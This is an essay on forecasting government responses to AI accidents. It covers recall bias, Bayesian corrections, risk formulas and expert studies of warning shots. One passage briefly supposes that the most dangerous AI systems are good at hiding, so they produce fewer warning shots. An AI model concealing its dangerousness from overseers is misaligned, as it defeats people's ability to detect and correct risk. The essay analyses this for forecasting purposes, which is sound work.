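A forecaster can count every event correctly within each class and still bias the estimate by choosing a class after seeing the counts. Suppose all seven classes in the table have the same true response rate, 20%, and the forecaster has a complete record of ten events in each. By chance alone, the highest of the seven observed rates will be 38% on average, and the lowest 5%.

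A writer can cite the class with the highest or lowest rate of government action, depending on whether they expect governments to act, and still describe real similarities between AI and that class. This is also selection on the outcome, but of classes instead of events, so a complete register of events doesn't prevent it. Real classes also differ in their true rates, which gives the writer an even wider range of rates to choose from.

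The remedy is to choose comparison classes by stated features before looking up any rates. A forecaster could write down the features, how to score them and how close a class must be to count. For another attack like that of July 2026, a threshold of 4 points out of 7 would select cyberattacks and nuclear accidents. The forecaster would then have to use both rates, and could not replace nuclear accidents with pandemics just because the result was inconvenient.

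This is hard because anyone who knows enough to score the classes also knows some of the outcomes. People in the field know, for example, that governments signed conventions after Chernobyl and did not ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19. A partial solution is for one person to describe the events without mentioning what governments did, and for a second person, ideally from outside the field, to score how closely each event resembles the AI incident.

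Choosing the features in advance prevents a forecaster from picking them to get a preferred rate, but it doesn't make them relevant. Two classes could match AI on six of seven features and differ on the only one that affects legislators. A forecaster can test a feature on events unrelated to AI, for instance by checking whether laws follow accidents more often in industries with few firms, as they did in the invented data on 40 accidents. There is little reason to include a feature that makes no difference in those events.

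## Calculating an estimate and its range of error

A forecaster can calculate a response rate for AI accidents in seven steps:

1. Write down the kind of event, the coding rule for a response, the country, the time limit and the comparison classes.
2. List every event that meets the definition, without looking up what governments did.
3. Score each event and count the responses.
4. Correct the count for scoring errors, and then for recall if the list came from memory.
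5. Subtract the background rate if the question is what an accident would change.
6. Allow for differences between classes, including the difference between those classes and AI.
7. Report a range that includes the uncertainty from every step.

The definitions should be written before looking at the outcomes, because knowing the outcomes can influence them. Someone who knows that no law followed an explosion may decide that the explosion was too small to count. If governments responded to 10 of 40 accidents, dropping 10 of the 30 without a response raises the rate from 25% to 33%. A forecaster who finds a definition unworkable can change it, but should then report the rate under both versions.

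A complete register is the best source for the list, but many forecasters have only the cases they remember. The example below therefore starts from 36 remembered accidents, 18 of which led to a response.

### Correcting the count

The apparent response rate is 50%. Suppose the coder is right about 90% of the accidents that led to a response and 90% of those that didn't. On average, the coder then misses 1.8 real responses and records 1.8 false ones, so the errors cancel and the rate stays at 50%.

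The recall correction then divides the observed odds of 18 to 18, or 1, by the recall ratio a/b from the earlier formula. The last column of the table assumes a 4% chance that the same policy change would happen in a comparable period without an accident.

| Recall ratio | Corrected response rate | Rise above a background rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 46 points |
| 3 | 25% | 21 points |
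| 9 | 10% | 6 points |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.8 points |

As the ratio increases from 3 to 20, the response rate falls by a factor of about five, but its rise above the background rate falls by a factor of more than 25. A forecaster estimating the effect of accidents therefore needs a better estimate of recall bias than one estimating only the response rate.

The background rate also limits how large the recall ratio can be. At a ratio of 24, the corrected rate is 1/25, or 4%, the same as the background rate. A higher ratio would imply that accidents make a new law less likely. Accidents can have that effect, but a forecaster who doesn't believe they do should rule out ratios above 24.

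The order of the two corrections matters. Memory selected the accidents before the coder scored them, so the forecaster has to remove the scoring errors first. Correcting for recall first would turn 50% into 10%, and the scoring correction would then give:

(0.10 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0

The forecaster would wrongly conclude that governments never respond.

A forecaster can measure the recall ratio in a field that has a complete register. For example, colleagues could list the accidents they remember before looking at the register. If they name 12 of the 20 accidents that led to a law and 12 of the 180 that didn't, the ratio is 60% divided by 6.7%, or 9. Applying that ratio to another field is still a guess, but other people can check how it was measured.

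### Small counts

Some classes contain only a handful of events. Suppose a complete record shows five accidents, two of which led to responses. The observed rate is 40%, but true rates of 15% and 70% would each produce exactly two responses about 13% to 14% of the time.

The beta-binomial model deals with this by treating the true rate as unknown. It describes the forecaster's beliefs about the rate with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They work roughly like counts of earlier events with and without a response. After x responses in n new events, the estimate is:

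(α + x) / (α + β + n)

A forecaster who starts out thinking every rate is equally likely sets both α and β to 1. Two responses in five accidents then give an estimate of 3/7, or 43%, with a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 12% and 78%. Another forecaster might start from a rate of 10% and give it as much weight as 20 earlier events, so that α is 2 and β is 18. The same five accidents would raise that forecaster's estimate to 4/25, or 16%. If none of the five had led to a response, it would have fallen to 8%.

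The model also better predicts how many responses there will be. If the rate were known to be 16%, the chance that none of the next ten accidents led to a response would be 17%. For the second forecaster, who is unsure of the rate, the chance is 23%, because the true rate may be well below 16%. Someone who treats an estimated rate as certain will therefore underestimate the chance of a long run of accidents without a response.

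### Partial pooling across classes

A forecaster with several comparison classes can use partial pooling, which moves each class's rate towards the average and moves the rates of small classes furthest. Calculating a separate rate for each class would give unreliable rates for the small ones, and calculating a single rate from all the events would hide real differences between classes.

The counts in the table are invented. The table assumes that the true rates of different classes follow a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 8, which has a mean of 20% and the same weight as ten observed events.

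| Class | Responses / events | Separate rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 5 | 60% | 33% |
| B | 2 / 20 | 10% | 13% |
| C | 10 / 50 | 20% | 20% |
| D | 0 / 5 | 0% | 13% |
| All together | 15 / 80 | 19% | |

Class A's estimated rate falls from 60% to 33% because five events are weak evidence that the class differs from the others. In a full analysis, the forecaster would estimate α and β from how much the classes differ beyond what chance would produce. With only four classes, those estimates would be rough.

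For AI, the spread between the classes matters more than the average. Treating all 80 events as one class gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 29% for the average rate. But AI is a new class, and under the assumed distribution a new class has a 95% chance of having a rate between 3% and 48%. Even this wider range assumes that AI is no more unusual than the other classes.

A single AI case would change the estimate only modestly. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to a response within two years, the estimate for AI would rise from 20% to 27%; otherwise it would fall to 18%.

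### Errors that the usual interval leaves out

For 18 responses in 36 cases, the usual 95% interval runs from 34% to 66%. It accounts only for chance variation between lists of 36 cases compiled in the same way, and all of those lists would share the same recall bias. If the recall ratio is 9, the true rate is 10%, far outside the interval. With 180 responses in 360 cases, the interval would narrow to between 45% and 55%, but it would still be centered on the biased estimate of 50%.

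The forecaster can include the other errors by working with the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, the recall correction becomes a subtraction, and the variances of independent errors add. The variance from chance is 1/18 + 1/18, or 0.11. If the forecaster is 95% sure that the recall ratio is between 3 and 20, with a middle value of about 7.7, that uncertainty adds 0.23. The spread between classes in the pooling example adds about 0.78.

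| Errors included | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with no correction for recall | 50% | 34% to 66% |
| Chance and recall | 11% | 4% to 29% |
| Chance, recall and differences between classes | 11% | 2% to 51% |

Chance accounts for only a tenth of the total variance in the last row. With ten times as many remembered cases, the final range would still be 2% to 48%. A forecaster would therefore gain more from finding a register or better comparison classes than from collecting more such cases.

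The calculation assumes that the 36 cases represent the average of the classes. It also ignores uncertainty about the coder's accuracy, which would widen the range further. Still, the range of 2% to 51% is good evidence against the claim that governments would respond to 90% of AI accidents, though it is too wide to decide between estimates of 10% and 30%.

### How much the response rate changes a risk forecast

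Such a wide range may or may not matter, depending on the forecast that uses it. Consider this invented formula for the risk of an AI catastrophe, where r is the response rate:

risk = 0.2 × (1 − 0.75 × r × 0.5)

The 0.2 is the risk if no accident leads to a response. The 0.75 is the chance that a warning shot happens in time, and the 0.5 is the share of the risk that a response would remove. If the 0.2 already includes the effect of laws that would pass anyway, r should be the rise above the background rate.

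The risk is about 19.6% if r is 5%, 18.1% if r is 25%, and 16.3% if r is 50%. Over the full range of r, from 2% to 51%, the risk falls only from about 19.9% to 16.2%. If r stays at 25% but the 0.2 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, the risk ranges from 9% to 36%. For someone who wants only the overall risk, time is better spent refining the 0.2 than refining r.

Errors in r matter much more when warning shots are almost certain and responses almost always work. If both probabilities were 1, the formula would reduce to 0.2 × (1 − r), and raising r from 5% to 50% would cut the risk from 19% to 10%. Errors have the largest proportional effect when r is high. Raising r from 90% to 95%, for example, would halve the risk from 2% to 1%.

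Errors in r also matter most in estimating how much warning shots help. In the original formula, responses to warning shots reduce the risk by 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 × r, which is about 0.4 percentage points if r is 5% and 3.8 points if r is 50%. A charity considering whether to draft laws before an accident would find this tenfold difference decisive, even though the total risk barely changes.

### An incident as evidence of danger

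The formula treats its factors as independent, but a warning shot is more likely if AI is dangerous. An accident can therefore both prompt a government to reduce the risk and show that the risk was higher than people thought.

Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that AI is hard to control and a two-in-three chance that it is fairly easy to control.

| | Hard to control | Easy to control | Average |
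|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning shot | 95% | 65% | 75% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a response | 50% | 5% | 20% |

The averages match the 0.75 and 0.2 in the formula. By Bayes' rule, a warning shot raises the chance that AI is hard to control from 33% to 42%. The risk without a response rises to:

0.42 × 50% + 0.58 × 5% ≈ 24%

If no warning shot happens, the risk falls to 8%. With r at 25% and a response that removes half the risk, the forecast before anything happens is 17.75%:

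0.75 × 24% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.5) + 0.25 × 8% = 17.75%

This is close to the 18.1% from the simple formula, so assuming independence causes little error in the overall risk here. It causes much more error when someone updates the forecast after an incident. After a warning shot, the forecast in this example rises to 21%, even with a possible government response included. Someone who saw the rise might conclude that warning shots are harmful, when the response lowers the risk from 24% to 21%.

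If responses removed 90% of the risk rather than half, a warning shot would lower the forecast instead of raising it, as long as r was above 74%. A warning shot would also lower the forecast if the most dangerous systems were good at hiding. For example, if the chance of a warning shot was 65% when AI was hard to control and 80% when it was easy, seeing one would lower the forecast from 20% to 18% before any government had acted.

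### What forecasters expect after a warning shot

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, has run two studies that asked people how an AI incident would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The answers mostly combine the effect of the response to the incident with what the incident would reveal about the danger.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and 13 of the questions went into a longer survey. The superforecasters answered all 13. Eleven experts each answered a random selection,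 so each question received only four to six expert answers.

A question added later, titled "AI causes large-scale deaths, ineffectual response", comes closest to asking about a failed response. It has three conditions, all of which must be met by 2050:

- AI systems "cause the deaths of >1m people", either "in a single incident, or a series of related incidents within a single year".
- A panel of experts judges that the deaths "were not the intention of a human or humans" with at least nominal control over the AI's decisions.
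- Within two years, a panel finds that "the collective global response to date" has lowered the chance of a similarly large incident in the following three years by less than 10%.

This definition of a response is strict, because new laws count only if experts think they have reduced the danger. A treaty that made another such incident 5% less likely would count as ineffective.

Only superforecasters answered this question, and on average they gave it a 6% chance. We can't tell from this figure how often they expected an ineffectual response, because it combines the chance of the deaths with the chance of such a response. If they put the chance of the deaths at 10%, they expected an ineffectual response 60% of the time, or 86% of the time if they put it at 7%.

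The superforecasters' extinction estimates would be 23 times higher on average if all three conditions were met, but this average depends heavily on one person. The average comes from seven answers, and it would also be about 23 if six were "no change" and one was a 156-fold increase.

Both groups also answered a question about an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", in which AI systems shut many people out of an important part of life by 2030. For example, AI might stop at least 1% of a country's population from using their money for a year, or at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. The five experts who answered gave this a 37% chance on average, and their extinction estimates would rise by an average factor of 1.9 if it happened. Multiplying the whole expert group's average of 17% by that factor gives about 32%.

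The wording may explain part of this rise. The expert who suggested the event described it as one with an insufficient response. The final question dropped that condition, but four of its five versions require the restrictions to last at least three months. If officials restored everyone's bank accounts within a week, the incident wouldn't count under those versions. The question therefore selects incidents partly by how badly people responded to them, so it can't show what experts expect after AI accidents in general.

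The interviews may also have favoured pessimistic questions. By default, interviewers asked for a series of increasingly strong signs that the risk was growing. One expert suggested a disaster that led to close cooperation between the United States and China, but the longer survey included no question based on that idea.

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 summary of *Conditional Trees*, Will Aldred asked why experts were so confident that a warning shot would raise the risk, when it might also make leaders take the danger seriously. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that the sample was very small and that this kind of incident might not prompt a useful reaction. She added that the institute's other study found the opposite for incidents with many deaths or great damage.

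That study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating and forecasting. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

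Participants also said how their estimates would change if various events happened by 2030. They spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four. The table gives the concerned group's medians.

| Event by 2030 | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots (ten-minute forecast) | 37% | 23% |
| Escalating warning shots (one-hour forecast) | 17% | 23% |
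| Warning shot (ten-minute forecast) | 32% | 22% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 22% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17% | 22% |
| US rule requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 21% | 21% |

"Escalating warning shots" means two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Morris was referring to the one-hour forecast, in which the group's estimate fell. In the ten-minute forecast it rose, as it did for the other warning shot. Perhaps participants who had more time thought harder about how governments would react. But the group had only 11 people, so chance or small differences in wording could also explain the reversal. The sceptics' median rose in both versions, from 0.1% to 0.3% in the ten-minute forecast and to 1.3% in the one-hour forecast.

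The two studies are also not independent, because the concerned group overlapped substantially with the experts in *Conditional Trees*. Together they show that people who worry about AI can expect an incident to raise or lower the risk, depending on the type of incident and perhaps on how long they think about it, but they don't show which expectation is right.

The last three rows of the table are relevant to the 0.5 in the risk formula, which is the share of the risk that a response would remove. The concerned group thought a US testing rule was 80% likely by 2030, but the median participant's estimate of catastrophe would not change if the rule were adopted. The estimate would be 59% lower if there were an international pause, but the group gave a pause only a 5% chance. A forecaster who defines a response loosely should therefore expect a high response rate but a small reduction in risk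 from each response. It would be a mistake to combine the 80% chance of a testing rule with the 59% reduction associated with a pause.

Even these figures reflect more than causal effects. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants considered everything an event would tell them about the world, not just what it would cause. For example, a government might require tests because AI had become alarming, so a participant who thought the rule useful could still report no change in the risk.

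### Asking experts for the response rate

Since the historical estimate is so uncertain, a forecaster might ask experts directly how likely governments are to act after an AI accident. Experts can consider details that a count of past disasters leaves out, such as a bill already before Congress, a developer with powerful allies, or the ways AI differs from every available comparison class.

But experts have read the same histories as everyone else. If they judge the chance of a response by recalling past disasters, the recall bias will affect their answers even if they never calculate a rate. Neither of the institute's studies tested this, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the main disagreements among experts was how adequately society would respond to dangerous AI. Sceptics tended to expect a good response to early signs of harm.

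Asking more experts reduces individual errors but not shared ones. If each expert's error has a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average of n experts is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten experts' errors were independent, with a σ of 15 percentage points, their average would have an error of about 4.7 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6 because the experts relied on similar examples, the average would have an error of 12 points, not much better than the 15 points for a single expert. The adversarial collaboration shows some sign of such dependence. For both groups, the most informative question due to be resolved by 2030 was whether people who shared their outlook would change their minds.

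Treating an expert's agreement with a remembered base rate as confirmation is also risky. If the forecaster remembers 18 responses in 36 cases and an expert independently guesses 50%, both figures may come from the same few famous disasters, in which case averaging them would not remove the bias.

A forecaster can measure an expert's bias with a register of accidents. The expert reads short descriptions of randomly chosen accidents, with the outcomes removed, and estimates the chance that a law followed each one. Suppose the estimates average 40%, but laws followed only 10% of the accidents. The expert's odds are then 0.67, six times the true odds of 0.11. If the same expert put the chance of a law after an AI accident at 50%, dividing those odds by six would give about 14%.

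This test measures recall bias together with any other tendency to overestimate government action. It works less well if the expert recognises the accidents, so the forecaster should ask which ones seemed familiar and leave them out. The correction also assumes that the expert would be as overconfident about AI as about the accidents on the register. An expert who knows AI policy well but has never followed chemical safety might be more accurate about AI, and the correction would then make a good forecast worse.
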